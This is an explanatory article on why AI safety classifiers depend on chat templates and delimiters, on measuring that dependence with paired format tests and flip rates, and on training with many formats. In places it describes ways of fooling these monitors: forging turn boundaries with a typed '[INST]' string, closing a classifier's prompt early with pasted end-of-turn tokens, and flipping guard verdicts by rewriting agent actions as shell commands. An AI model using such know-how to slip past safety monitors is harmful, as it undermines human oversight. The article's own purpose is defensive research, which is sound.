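# Training safety classifiers on many chat formats so that they do not depend on one template

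## Conversation formats and how a safety classifier comes to rely on one

A safety classifier, or guard model, classifies a prompt, a response or an agent's action as safe or unsafe. Companies that build products on large language models run one beside the main model as a filter. It can check a user's message before the main model answers, or the answer before the user sees it. With agents, which are language models that act through software tools, it can check an action before the software carries it out. Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and the Qwen team's Qwen3Guard are well-known examples. All three are language models that their developers trained further on examples with safety labels.

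A language model takes in a single run of text, so a conversation must be written out with markers showing who said what before the classifier can assess it. One application puts "User:" in front of a message, another wraps it in XML tags, and a third stores it as a JSON record. The format does not change what the two parties said, so it should not affect the safety verdict. Sometimes it does, typically because the classifier was trained on only one format. The obvious remedy is to train on the same conversations written in many formats.

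### From text to verdict

*Shieldstral* (2026) describes a classifier of 3 billion parameters whose workings are easy to follow. Its input is a piece of content and a yes/no question about it, for instance whether the content promotes violence. Like any language model, it gives a number, called a logit, to every token that might come next (a token is a word or a piece of a word from the model's fixed vocabulary). Shieldstral uses only the logits for "yes" and "no" and turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

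$$s = \frac{\exp(z_{\text{yes}})}{\exp(z_{\text{yes}}) + \exp(z_{\text{no}})}$$

Shieldstral's verdict is "yes" when the score is above its threshold of 0.5 and "no" when the score is below it.

The score depends only on the gap between the two logits. A gap of 0.4 in favour of "yes" gives a score of 0.60, and the same gap in favour of "no" gives 0.40. A small disturbance flips the verdict on an item this close to the threshold. An item with a gap of 5 in favour of "yes" scores 0.993 and keeps its verdict even if a change of format removes most of the gap. So a change of format can shift scores a good deal without changing many verdicts, and a small shift can change many verdicts when many items are near the threshold.

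Other classifiers write their verdict in words. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes one trained to answer "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" and to name the category of harm. Strict mode counts "controversial" as unsafe and loose mode counts it as safe, so the modes act as a threshold with two settings.

A stricter threshold catches more harm and also blocks more innocent conversations. Take an invented test of 1,000 conversations, 100 of them unsafe:

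| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe items that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are unsafe: 80 of 125, or 64%. F1, the usual headline number for guard models, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

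$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.64 \times 0.80}{0.64 + 0.80} \approx 0.71$$

F1 is a poor measure of the effects of format because it can stay the same when the classifier's verdicts change. Suppose the classifier sees the 1,000 conversations from the table in another format and now flags 90 of the unsafe ones and 63 of the safe ones. F1 is still 0.71, but at least 28 verdicts have changed and the false-positive rate has risen from 5% to 7%. F1 also depends on the proportion of unsafe conversations in the test set. With the original recall and false-positive rate but only 100 safe conversations instead of 900, it would be 0.86.

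### Chat templates, special tokens and typed markers

Chat models also need markers, and each has its own. A program that uses a chat model stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (user, assistant or system) and some content. The chat template is the fixed pattern that turns this list into one sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model still only continues a sequence, and that the markers let it follow the structure of the chat.

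No standard template exists. Hugging Face gives the example of two models that different teams tuned from the same base, Mistral-7B. One uses markers at the start and end of each user message, and the other uses a marker for each speaker's role. Either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. Even a single company's templates change over time. Mistral's *Templates* lists versions for successive tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens), and some differ only in whether there is a space next to a marker.

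A delimiter is any marker that shows where a turn begins or ends and who is speaking. It may be ordinary text, such as the word "User" and a colon, which the tokenizer splits like any other text. Or it may be a special token, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as a reserved vocabulary entry that carries structure rather than linguistic content.

Mistral's *Control Tokens* shows why it matters whether a template marks turns with ordinary text or with a dedicated token. The company's first template marked user messages with the string `[INST]` as ordinary text. The tokenizer could split that string into three tokens, and a user could type it in the middle of a message to forge a turn boundary. Mistral then replaced the string with a single new token ID that no typed text produces. Its documentation now uses the brackets only to show that ID to human readers.

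A safety classifier usually receives the conversation it judges as text, so another model's special tokens appear as their printed names, which the classifier's tokenizer splits into fragments. The problem can be worse if the two models share a vocabulary. Llama Guard 4, for example, has the same tokenizer as the Llama 4 chat models. Depending on its settings, the tokenizer could convert the printed name of an end-of-turn token in a pasted transcript into the real token, which would close the classifier's own prompt too early.

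### The outer template and the inner rendering

A classifier's input has two layers of formatting. The outer template is the classifier's own chat template and instructions. The inner rendering is the conversation being judged, written out as text inside the outer template.

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the full prompt for Llama Guard 4. The prompt starts with special tokens that open a user message, followed by a sentence that sets the task, a list of unsafe categories, and the conversation between BEGIN CONVERSATION and END CONVERSATION tags. It ends with instructions for the answer and special tokens that open the assistant's reply. Meta notes that the tags around each part are normal text, not special tokens. The example below shortens this layout and shows one exchange about the colour of the sky in three formats. Only the plain-label version follows Meta's format.

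| Layer | What stands there |
| --- | --- |
| Outer template, before | Task, category list, the tag BEGIN CONVERSATION |
| Inner rendering, plain labels | `User: What colour is the sky? Agent: It is blue.` |
| Inner rendering, Markdown | `**User:** What colour is the sky? **AI:** It is blue.` |
| Inner rendering, JSON | `[{"role": "user", "content": "What colour is the sky?"}, {"role": "assistant", "content": "It is blue."}]` |
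| Outer template, after | The tag END CONVERSATION, then instructions to assess only the last "Agent" message and to answer "safe" or "unsafe" |

The last row matters because the instructions refer to an "Agent" message, and neither the Markdown nor the JSON version contains that word. A person would see at once that "AI" and "assistant" both refer to the agent. A classifier can probably make that connection too, but its training never required it to. Qwen3Guard's instructions use another name, asking about the last response of the "ASSISTANT".

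The outer template and the role labels inside it can change independently. An older Llama Guard used an outer template built on the bracketed INST markers, with the same "User:" and "Agent:" labels inside it as now. These labels also differ from the chat models' own role names. For one version of the guard, Meta warns developers that the capitalisation differs from the Llama 3.1 prompt format. Fixed inner formats are common in other classifiers too. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that checks a response while the chat model is still producing it, and gives one template for both training and use, again with "User:" and "Agent:". Shieldstral is an exception, since its training data mixes several families of delimiters.

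Operators rarely have cause to touch the outer template, which comes with the classifier. The inner rendering is where deployments go their own way.

### Where other formats come from

An operator who has the conversation as a list of messages can write it out in the classifier's format, and Meta offers a helper function for this. Mismatches occur when that list is missing or overlooked. A team may give the classifier the prompt exactly as it went to the chat model, still in that model's template. It may run the classifier on application logs, where an earlier program has already flattened each conversation into lines with timestamps and account names. A support product may store its chats as Markdown for its staff to read, or as JSON because its database uses that format.

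Agents add to the range of formats that a safety classifier may have to read. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) lists plain text, chat transcripts, JSON tool logs and the traces of agent frameworks such as LangChain and AutoGen among these formats. Some of its comparisons involve more than a change of format, which would alter only how the same evidence is written, because an agent's trace contains tool calls and results that a bare prompt lacks.

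*ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) isolates one such case. Developers train and test guards for agents on structured tool calls, each a tool name with its arguments in JSON, but coding agents send most of their actions through one or two general tools that run code or shell commands. The guard then receives a hotel reservation, for example, as a line of Python or a shell command inside a string. Several guards change their verdict when the same reservation is written this way.

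### Why ordinary training permits the dependence

Training adjusts a classifier's parameters $\theta$ so as to lower a loss, a number that grows as its outputs move away from the correct labels. Let $x$ be a conversation, $y$ its label, $r_f(x)$ the text of the conversation in format $f$, and $h_\theta$ the classifier. With $\ell$ for the loss on a single item, the average loss in format $f$ is

$$L_f(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(h_\theta(r_f(x)),\, y)\big]$$

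If format $f$ makes up a share $\pi_f$ of the training data, then training minimises

$$L_{\text{train}}(\theta) = \sum_{f \in F_{\text{train}}} \pi_f \, L_f(\theta)$$

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) uses the same weighted sum for training data from several environments. The operator cares about $L_{f^*}(\theta)$, the loss in the deployment's format $f^*$, but the sum does not include this term when $f^*$ is not in $F_{\text{train}}$. *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) makes the more general point that data from the training domains alone is not enough to determine the worst loss over all domains, including unseen ones.

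In an extreme case, a classifier could give the same outputs as a good classifier on every text in a training format and answer "safe" to everything else. The two would have the same training loss, and more data in the training formats would not distinguish them, but the flawed classifier would miss every unsafe conversation in the new format $f^*$.

Training probably won't produce that second classifier, because a network uses the same parameters for all its inputs, and a guard model starts out as a language model already trained on a great deal of Markdown, XML and JSON. Much of what it learns about harm in one format may well apply to others. The formula shows only that the loss doesn't require this transfer, so its extent has to be measured for each classifier.

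A classifier can come to depend on a format even when the format carries no information about the label. Suppose that every training conversation marks its turns with "User:" and "Agent:". The classifier can then find the response it must judge by looking for "Agent:". This rule never fails in training, so nothing penalises it. A JSON record lacks that string, and the classifier may judge the wrong party's words, or both parties' together.

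The problem is worse when format correlates with the label. Developers often merge datasets from different sources. Suppose 95% of the unsafe items mark the user with "Human:" and 95% of the safe ones use "User:". With equal numbers of each, a rule that uses only the marker can reduce the average loss (cross-entropy, the standard choice) to 0.20, compared with 0.69 for predicting 50% every time. In a product that writes "User:" everywhere, the same rule passes every unsafe conversation. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the term "shortcuts" for such rules, which do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) attributes shortcut learning to ordinary training, which favors whichever feature better predicts the label in the training data.

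Shortcuts also tend to persist once a model has learned them. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains that once a shortcut lets the model classify most examples correctly and with confidence, the loss on those examples flattens out, leaving little signal to push the model towards the features that matter. Developers of guard models already take precautions against shortcuts based on wording. Zhao and colleagues paired unsafe requests with harmless ones of the same shape, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the classifier would not learn to treat the verb "make" as a sign of harm. The same reasoning applies to delimiters, which the classifier should not learn to rely on either.

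Adding formats to the training data adds terms to the sum, so a rule that works only for "Agent:" now raises the training loss, but the sum still doesn't include $f^*$. *DivIL* (2025) observes that training environments can differ from one another and still all be unlike the test environment, in which case models still learn shortcuts. For example, a classifier trained on a dozen variants of bracketed labels might learn very little about JSON.

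A low average loss can also hide poor performance on one format in the training set. If a format makes up 1% of the data and has a loss of 2.0 while all the others have 0.1, the average is 0.119, and bringing that format down to 0.1 would lower the average by only 0.019. The average can also be low when the classifier scores the same conversation differently across formats. An unsafe item that scores 0.95 with plain labels and 0.55 in JSON counts as correct both times at a threshold of 0.5. Pham and colleagues observe that classification alone does not force a guard model to treat different views of the same case consistently.

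## Measuring how much a classifier's verdict depends on format

The most direct way to measure a classifier's dependence on format is to give it the same items in two formats and count the verdicts that change. The share that changes is the flip rate. Write $v$ for the classifier's verdict, $r_0$ for the original format, $r_f$ for the new one and $n$ for the number of items:

$$\text{FR}_f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[v(r_f(x_i)) \neq v(r_0(x_i))\big]$$

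The bracket is 1 when the two verdicts differ and 0 when they agree. The calculation needs no safety labels, but it measures the effect of format only if the two versions are otherwise identical, and ensuring this takes most of the work in a good test.

### Steps of a paired test

The tester takes a labelled set of items and uses a program to put each one in a new format without changing its content or label. A language model could do this too, but it might change a word that matters, and then the old label might no longer apply. If developers trained the classifier on several formats, the new one should come from a family of formats that they held out of training.

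The tester then parses each rewritten item back into its parts and drops any item that does not match the original exactly. This catches formatting accidents, such as a message in a plain-label format being split in two because one of its lines starts with "User:".

Next comes a placebo condition, a change too trivial to matter, such as a space at the end of the text. Some verdicts flip even then. Hosted models can answer the same input differently on two occasions, and any change in the tokens can tip an item near the threshold. The figure to report is the flip rate above placebo:

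$$\Delta_f = \text{FR}_f - \text{FR}_{\text{placebo}}$$

Subtracting the rate at which a model changes its verdicts on a repeated, identical prompt can change which model looks more stable. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, asked general-purpose models to judge records of agents' actions against a written safety policy, then reworded the policy without changing its meaning. GPT-5.4-mini changed about 8% of its verdicts and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 4%. Given the identical prompt again, GPT-5.4-mini changed 6.8% of its verdicts and Haiku 0.7%. Subtracting these rates leaves 1.1% for GPT-5.4-mini, which is within the margin of error, and 3.6% for Haiku.

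The flip rate doesn't show whether verdicts changed from safe to unsafe or the reverse, so the tester also reports how the false-positive rate and recall change. The threshold should stay the same across formats, because an operator who chose it on one format would keep it when deploying the classifier on another, and choosing a new one for each format would hide the shift. The tester can still re-tune the threshold as a separate check. If a new threshold restores the old error rates, the format moved the scores up or down but left safe and unsafe items as well separated as before.

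Another problem is that classifiers that write their verdicts in words sometimes give no readable verdict. When Weng and colleagues excluded these outputs, rewording the policy flipped 7.6% of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts above the baseline. Counting each unreadable answer to a reworded policy as a flip raised the figure to 26.6%. A tester should report both numbers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the prompt sensitivity reported for language models to rigid rules for extracting answers, and found little sensitivity with well-designed rules.

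### Why accuracy can hide a shift

Like F1, accuracy can stay level while verdicts change. With only two verdicts, every flip either turns a right answer into a wrong one or a wrong answer into a right one. The flip rate is the sum of these two shares, while the change in accuracy is the difference between them. If a classifier has accuracy $a_0$ in the original format and $a_f$ in the new one, then

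$$|a_f - a_0| \;\leq\; \text{FR}_f \;\leq\; (1 - a_0) + (1 - a_f)$$

A classifier that is 90% accurate in each of two formats could give different verdicts on anywhere from 0% to 20% of items. The figure reaches 20% when the classifier's mistakes in the two formats are on entirely different items.

ToolRosetta, the test of agent guards by Demirkiran and Ernstberger, provides a real case. Their figures imply that Llama 4 Maverick changed 83 of 1,220 verdicts when a program rewrote the agents' actions as shell commands. It went from right to wrong on 45 steps and from wrong to right on 38, so its accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points. (More than half of those flips are probably noise, since 4.2% of its verdicts changed under the placebo.)

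Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of safe items that pass, has a similar weakness because it changes little when recall and the false-positive rate rise together. In the same test, Safiron, a guard for agents' plans, went from blocking 16% of harmless actions to 63%. Its recall also rose, from 31% to 66%, so its balanced accuracy fell by only 6 points.

### ToolRosetta's design

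ToolRosetta is the best example so far of a paired format test for safety classifiers. Its items come from TS-Bench, a benchmark that Mou, Xue and colleagues built for guards that check an agent's actions one at a time (*ToolSafe*, 2026). Each item covers a single step and contains the user's request, the history so far, the agent's proposed action, usually a description of the available tools, and a label.

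The main test uses two parts of TS-Bench. In the AgentDojo part, which has 1,220 steps (352 unsafe), the danger comes from instructions that an attacker has planted in material the agent reads. In the AgentHarm part, which has 718 usable steps (512 unsafe), the user asks for something harmful.

An action in TS-Bench normally consists of a line of reasoning, the name of a tool and the tool's arguments in JSON. Demirkiran and Ernstberger kept everything else the same and rewrote the call. Here is how an invented bank transfer would look:

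| Form | The proposed action |
| --- | --- |
| Original | Tool `send_money`, arguments `{"recipient": "Anna", "amount": 50}` |
| Python | Tool `execute_python`, code `send_money(recipient='Anna', amount=50)` |
| Shell | Tool `execute_bash`, command `send_money --recipient Anna --amount 50` |
| Prose | "I will now send 50 to Anna." |

A program wrote the Python and shell forms and parsed them back. Of 7,182 steps across TS-Bench, 6,764 had arguments that a program could read, and all of those came back unchanged. The prose form was much harder to check than the code forms. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the sentences, and a second model recovered the exact tool and arguments from 1,745 of 1,921. The 185 sentences on which a checking model failed then needed individual review.

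The test has two placebos. One adds a space after the action. The other leaves the action unchanged but adds a description of the `execute_python` tool to the tool list, because the Python and shell forms also need an extra tool description. This unused description alone raised Llama 4 Maverick's recall on AgentDojo by 3.7 points. The Python and shell results below therefore report flips in excess of the second placebo's, while changes in error rates are relative to the original steps.

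Demirkiran and Ernstberger calculated margins of error with a bootstrap clustered by trajectory (one agent run). A bootstrap draws a new test set at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. They did this 1,000 times and took the interval from the spread of the results. They drew whole runs because steps from the same run share a request and much of their history. Drawing single steps would have treated near-copies as independent evidence and made the intervals too narrow.

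### Frontier models held steady and most specialised guards did not

The eleven guards were five specialised models, five general-purpose models with a safety prompt, and a control version of Gemini 3.8 Flash that never received the user's request. The table gives the AgentDojo results for all but the control, in percentage points.

| Guard | Flips above placebo, Python | Flips above placebo, shell | False-positive rate, shell | Recall, shell |
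| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safiron | 9.7 | 43.1 | +47.1 | +34.9 |
| AgentDoG | 10.8 | 18.8 | +29.8 | 0.0 |
| ShieldAgent | 14.4 | 22.5 | +26.8 | +6.2 |
| TS-Guard | 5.1 | 15.6 | +21.2 | +6.6 |
| StepGuard | 1.2 | 1.1 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | +2.5 | +0.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.6 | 2.6 | +1.5 | +1.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 1.2 | 1.8 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
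| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On AgentDojo, Gemini changed no verdicts in either the Python or the shell form. This is weak evidence that it can interpret the rewritten action, because the signs of an attack in AgentDojo are mostly in the history, which stayed the same. A guard that ignored the proposed action would also have had no flips. AgentHarm is a better test, since there the call itself does the harm. Gemini's flip rate on AgentHarm also stayed within 0.3 points of placebo, but its false-positive rate rose by 3.4 points in the shell form, the largest change in any error rate for Gemini or Claude across the two forms.

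The verdicts of the four specialised guards that shifted with format on AgentDojo also shifted on AgentHarm, where the shell form raised their false-positive rates by 11 to 17 points. Three of the four, AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and Safiron, judge whole trajectories or plans, so Demirkiran and Ernstberger had to adapt the steps for them. All three did poorly even on the original format, in which AgentDoG blocked 63% of the harmless AgentDojo steps. The results show that these three guards' verdicts are unstable, but they don't measure how well the guards would work in their intended role.

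Changing the format does not always make a guard stricter. Nemotron did slightly better on AgentHarm in the shell form, where its false-positive rate fell by 5.8 points and its recall barely changed.

### TS-Guard in detail

TS-Guard is the clearest case because it judges single steps and did well on the original steps. Mou and colleagues trained it from Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correctly assessing the request, any link to an attack, and the safety of the action. The steps it was trained on had JSON arguments.

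On AgentDojo, the shell form changed 237 of its 1,220 verdicts. The published rates and counts imply this breakdown:

| | Newly blocked | Newly passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe steps (868) | 196 | 12 |
| Unsafe steps (352) | 26 | 3 |

On net, the classifier flagged 184 more of the 868 safe steps as unsafe, which raised the false-positive rate from 7.8% to 29%. The 95% interval for that rise is 17.7 to 24.2 percentage points. The classifier also flagged a net 23 more of the 352 unsafe steps, which raised recall from 88% to 95%. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.903 to 0.829.

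Demirkiran and Ernstberger take that fall as proof that TS-Guard lost some of its ability to tell safe from unsafe actions and did not simply become stricter, but either could explain the results. A stricter threshold on the original format would also have raised both rates and could have lowered balanced accuracy. The difference matters because a new threshold can correct a uniform shift in scores but cannot restore lost discrimination. To tell which happened, a tester would have to compare the two formats across a range of thresholds.

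Nesting one tool call inside another doesn't alone explain the result, because the Python form has the same nesting and raised the false-positive rate by only 5.3 points. Looking unlike JSON doesn't alone explain it either, because the prose form looks even less like JSON and left the rate unchanged. TS-Guard may have trouble parsing shell syntax, or it may have learned to associate shell commands with danger.

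TS-Guard's verdicts also depended on format when its training data had covered similar content. That data included three of the ten domains of ASB, another source of TS-Bench steps. On 4,826 ASB test steps, the shell form raised TS-Guard's false-positive rate by 37.8 points, well above the rise on AgentDojo.

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026), a companion study, suggests that this effect is large compared with that of changing the wording. It took the same AgentDojo steps and changed only the user's request. Paraphrasing the request in English flipped 1.4% of TS-Guard's verdicts above placebo, and translating it into five other languages flipped 3.4% on average. Putting the action in shell form flipped 15.6%. The three changes rank in the same order for AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and Safiron. The comparison is loose because a guard's verdict should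 depend more on the action it is judging than on the request behind it.

The companion study also gives a reason why margins of error based on trajectories may be too narrow, though hardly by enough to cast doubt on a shift of 21 points. The AgentDojo steps come from 589 trajectories but only 58 different user instructions, and a single instruction can strongly affect the results. Translating one of them into Turkish raised the share of its steps that TS-Guard blocked from 12% to 92%.

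### Why StepGuard held steady

StepGuard was also trained on JSON calls, but its error rates barely changed when the calls were in shell form. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes several differences from TS-Guard that might explain this.

StepGuard's training data contains groups of agent runs that share the same history up to a risky step, then diverge into one unsafe action and two safe alternatives. Each group also has a harmless run that uses similar tools, which should discourage the guard from treating a tool's name as a sign of danger. The data also includes pairs of authorised and unsafe uses of 15 sensitive tools, including `shell_command`. StepGuard may therefore have seen harmless shell commands in training, which would make the shell form less new to it than to TS-Guard. The training method also differs, giving more weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe,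 the guard currently gets wrong more often.

Some explanations for StepGuard's steady error rates look weak. Its base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, can't be sufficient, because AgentDoG started from the same model and its false-positive rate rose by 30 points. Receiving each action as a parsed record of tool and arguments can't be sufficient either, because AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and Safiron also received actions that way. Higher accuracy, which may leave fewer scores near the threshold, looks weak as an explanation too. StepGuard is more accurate than TS-Guard on AgentDojo, but the two have nearly the same balanced accuracy on AgentHarm, where StepGuard's error rates also held steady.

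Zheng and colleagues tested some of these ingredients separately, but only on steps in the usual format. For example, adding the harmless runs with similar tools raised F1 on AgentHarm from 69.2 to 75.2. Nobody has yet retrained StepGuard without the `shell_command` pairs, or without the matched histories, and repeated the shell test. StepGuard's stability shows that a small specialised guard can withstand this change of format, but until someone runs those tests, developers can't tell from it how to build another one.

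StepGuard's verdicts also depend on some of the context around the action. On AgentHarm, the shell form flipped 10.5% of its verdicts, only 3.6 percentage points more than the placebo. The placebo, an unused tool description, must therefore have flipped about 6.9% by itself, compared with 1.8% for an added space. Subtracting the placebo isolates the effect of shell syntax, but an operator who often changes the list of tools would also want to know the 6.9% figure.

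### Changing the outer template

ToolRosetta varies how the judged material is written, while Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, varied the instructions around it, which belong to the outer template. Five guards each classified 1,445 prompts under seven instruction templates, six written for particular guards and one minimal and generic. Young measured the difference between each guard's highest and lowest accuracy. FormatSpread, an earlier tool that Sclar and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), similarly estimates the spread of a model's performance across plausible prompt formats.

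The last two columns below come from a separate comparison in Young's paper of 1,300 prompts from public datasets with 145 new ones written for the study. All figures are percentages except the range, which is in percentage points.

| Guard | Accuracy across templates | Range | Public prompts | New prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.8–86.8 | 1.0 | 91.0 | 33.8 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 81.1–82.3 | 1.2 | 84.8 | 46.9 |
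| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.1–62.4 | 3.3 | 60.9 | 51.0 |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 54.3–61.1 | 6.8 | 64.8 | 24.1 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 48.6–69.3 | 20.7 | 66.2 | 27.6 |

ShieldGemma clearly depends on its instructions, since it scored 20.7 points lower with the generic template than with its best one. The small ranges are harder to interpret because the test had no placebo and Young reports no flip rates. As a rough substitute for a placebo, we can compare the two results the paper gives for each guard under its own template, one from the main comparison and one from the template test. They differ by 0.1 to 0.8 points, so Qwen3Guard's range of 1.0 is not much more than noise.

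Its verdicts may still have been unstable. By the inequality above, accuracies of 85.8% and 86.8% are compatible with a flip rate from 1% to 27%. The true rate is probably near the low end, but confirming that would require comparing the verdicts item by item.

Young's rules could not extract a verdict from between 13% and 21% of Nemotron's outputs. Some of its 6.8-point range may therefore reflect failures to answer in the expected form rather than changed assessments of the prompt. An operator has to deal with both, but the formatting failures may be much easier to fix.

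Of the five guards Young tested, Qwen3Guard was the most stable across templates, but its accuracy fell the most on new prompts, from 91.0% to 33.8%. Granite Guardian was almost as stable and lost 37.9 points, about as much as ShieldGemma, the least stable. These results are evidence against Young's conclusion that Qwen3Guard's steady accuracy, even with the generic template, indicates "true semantic understanding", and against the suggestion that stability across templates may be a proxy for how well a guard generalises.

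Stable verdicts across templates also do not show that a classifier understands the content. A filter that blocks every prompt containing the word "bomb" would give the same verdicts under all seven templates without any such understanding. Stability rules out reliance on the template, but not shortcuts based on the content.

Qwen3Guard's low score on new prompts may partly reflect a different definition of unsafe, so the drop is not a clean test of understanding either. Young expected guards to refuse 135 of the 145 prompts, but the published examples include a plea for a late refund after a grandmother's death, which a guard trained to detect violence or malware might reasonably let through. Even so, the results do not support using template stability as a measure of comprehension.

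A better test would combine a change that should not affect verdicts with one that should. Weng and colleagues tested models on safety policies this way, both rewording a policy and replacing a strict version with a lenient one. The replacement changed between 32% and 71% of the models' verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. A model that ignored the policy would have done perfectly on the rewordings but failed on the replacement. A format test could likewise include pairs of conversations that differ in one detail that should change the verdict.

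### Added text is not a change of format

Some tests change the content of the input as well as its layout, so their flip rates don't measure the effect of format alone. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), for example, a program looks up documents relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guards on 6,795 harmful queries, with and without five passages from Wikipedia. Adding the passages flipped 10.9% of verdicts on average when the guards judged the query, and 8.4% when they judged a chat model's response to it. Of the flips on queries, 72% turned a right verdict into a wrong one.

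The design resembles a paired format test, since the harmful query stays the same and the added passages are harmless. But the guard must also process several paragraphs of new text, and the results suggest that this text affects its verdict. A single passage was enough to cause many of the flips. Randomly chosen passages also caused flips, so the passages did not have to be relevant to the query.

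When She and colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 safe queries that guards tend to block by mistake, most flips were corrections from "unsafe" to "safe". Harmless text seems to push verdicts towards "safe" whether or not the query is safe. In ToolRosetta, which kept the content fixed, the specialised guards whose verdicts changed mostly shifted towards "unsafe".

One condition in ToolRosetta changes content by removing the agent's stated reasoning. This flipped 12.5% of AgentDoG's verdicts above placebo on AgentDojo and none of StepGuard's. Claude's false-positive rate fell by 3.2 points, probably because the reasoning often repeated the attacker's instruction. These results reflect which evidence a guard uses, so training on more delimiters would not necessarily change them. In some cases it shouldn't, since an agent's reasoning can be relevant to whether its action is safe.

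The retrieval study can't show how much of its effect comes from format, because it put the passages inside a template with wording of its own. Testing the same template with the query but no passages would separate the two effects. Verdict flips between the plain query and the template without passages would measure the effect of format, and any further flips after adding the passages would measure the effect of the added text.

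## Rendering each training exchange in many formats

Developers can make a classifier less dependent on one format by writing its training conversations in several formats without changing the content or labels. This method, called format augmentation, costs almost nothing because a program does the rewriting. Mistral used it for Shieldstral, which it released in August 2026. According to *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), the aim was to stop the model from overfitting to one style.

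### Shieldstral's recipe

Every input to Shieldstral consists of a system message, which never changes, and a user message with three tagged fields:

- Instruct gives the context and the level of strictness, for example that the reader is a strict moderator with a low tolerance.
- Query asks the yes/no question.
- Document holds the content to judge.

Mistral assembled about 54 million training samples, most of them from public safety datasets with incompatible labels. A separate program for each dataset turns its items into the three fields, drawing the wording of the instruction and the query at random from pools of paraphrases. If the item is a lone prompt, the document field gets the raw text. If it is a prompt with a response, the program picks a format at random from seven families, each with several variants. *Shieldstral* gives one example per family. Here they are, filled in with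 an invented exchange:

| Family | The exchange in that format |
| --- | --- |
| Basic labels | `Prompt: Can I freeze cooked rice? Response: Yes, for about a month.` |
| Bracketed | `[User] Can I freeze cooked rice? [Assistant] Yes, for about a month.` |
| XML-style | `<user>Can I freeze cooked rice?</user> <assistant>Yes, for about a month.</assistant>` |
| Markdown | `**User:** Can I freeze cooked rice? **Assistant:** Yes, for about a month.` |
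| Role-based | `Human: Can I freeze cooked rice? AI: Yes, for about a month.` |
| Conversational | `User says: Can I freeze cooked rice? Bot replies: Yes, for about a month.` |
| Minimal | `Can I freeze cooked rice? Yes, for about a month.` |

Each training example gets one randomly drawn format. The exchange about rice might appear only in brackets and the next exchange only in XML, but every format family appears many times across the dataset.

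Shieldstral's average F1 on text safety benchmarks is 84.9%, level with GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model nearly seven times its size. This result reflects the whole method, and some parts other than the formats have large effects. On a validation set of fine-grained policies, adding training texts written by a language model raised F1 from 61.1% to 84.4%, and merging three versions of the model raised it to 88.7%. None of the paper's ablations (comparisons that change one part of the method at a time) varied the formats, so the formats' contribution to the 84.9% is unknown. It could be close to zero, because a benchmark that presents every item in one format doesn't measure stability across formats.

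### What the recipe leaves fixed

The wording of the instruction and query varies between examples, but the outer structure (the system message, the three tags and their order) stays the same. This is probably harmless, because an operator can copy the outer structure from Mistral's documentation. Some developers vary more of the format. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) describes Roblox Guard 1.0, whose training data varies the instruction template, and a comparison model trained on the same data with a single fixed template.

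Lone prompts enter training as raw text, according to the paper, but the examples in Mistral's guide for developers, *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, put `[User]` in front of them. This mismatch seems to do no damage in clear cases, where a question about exercise scores 0.003 and one about hurting someone undetected scores 0.986. But a borderline example in the guide, a request for a scary story on a children's platform, scores 0.531, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.12 between the two logits. If removing `[User]` shifted the gap by slightly more than that towards "no", the verdict would flip. An operator could find out how often this happens by running a sample of real prompts with and without `[User]`.

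Each of the seven examples also contains just one prompt and one response, with no system messages or tool calls, and none is in JSON. Mistral's guide shows a conversation of four messages in brackets, and Shieldstral correctly passes the final response with a score of 0.018, but that is one easy item in a familiar style. Mistral's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, advises developers that "any consistent delimiter works" for a prompt and response. This may be true of new labels that resemble the old ones, but it is a guess for JSON records or agent logs.

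### Choosing the formats

The training data should include the operator's own formats, as well as any that its logs and databases produce. The other formats should differ in structure, not only in wording. Four of Shieldstral's seven families (basic labels, Markdown, role-based and conversational) put a name and a colon before each message, so the set is less varied than it looks. A developer with room for one more family would gain more variety from JSON, where the text sits inside nested, quoted fields, than from another pair of names.

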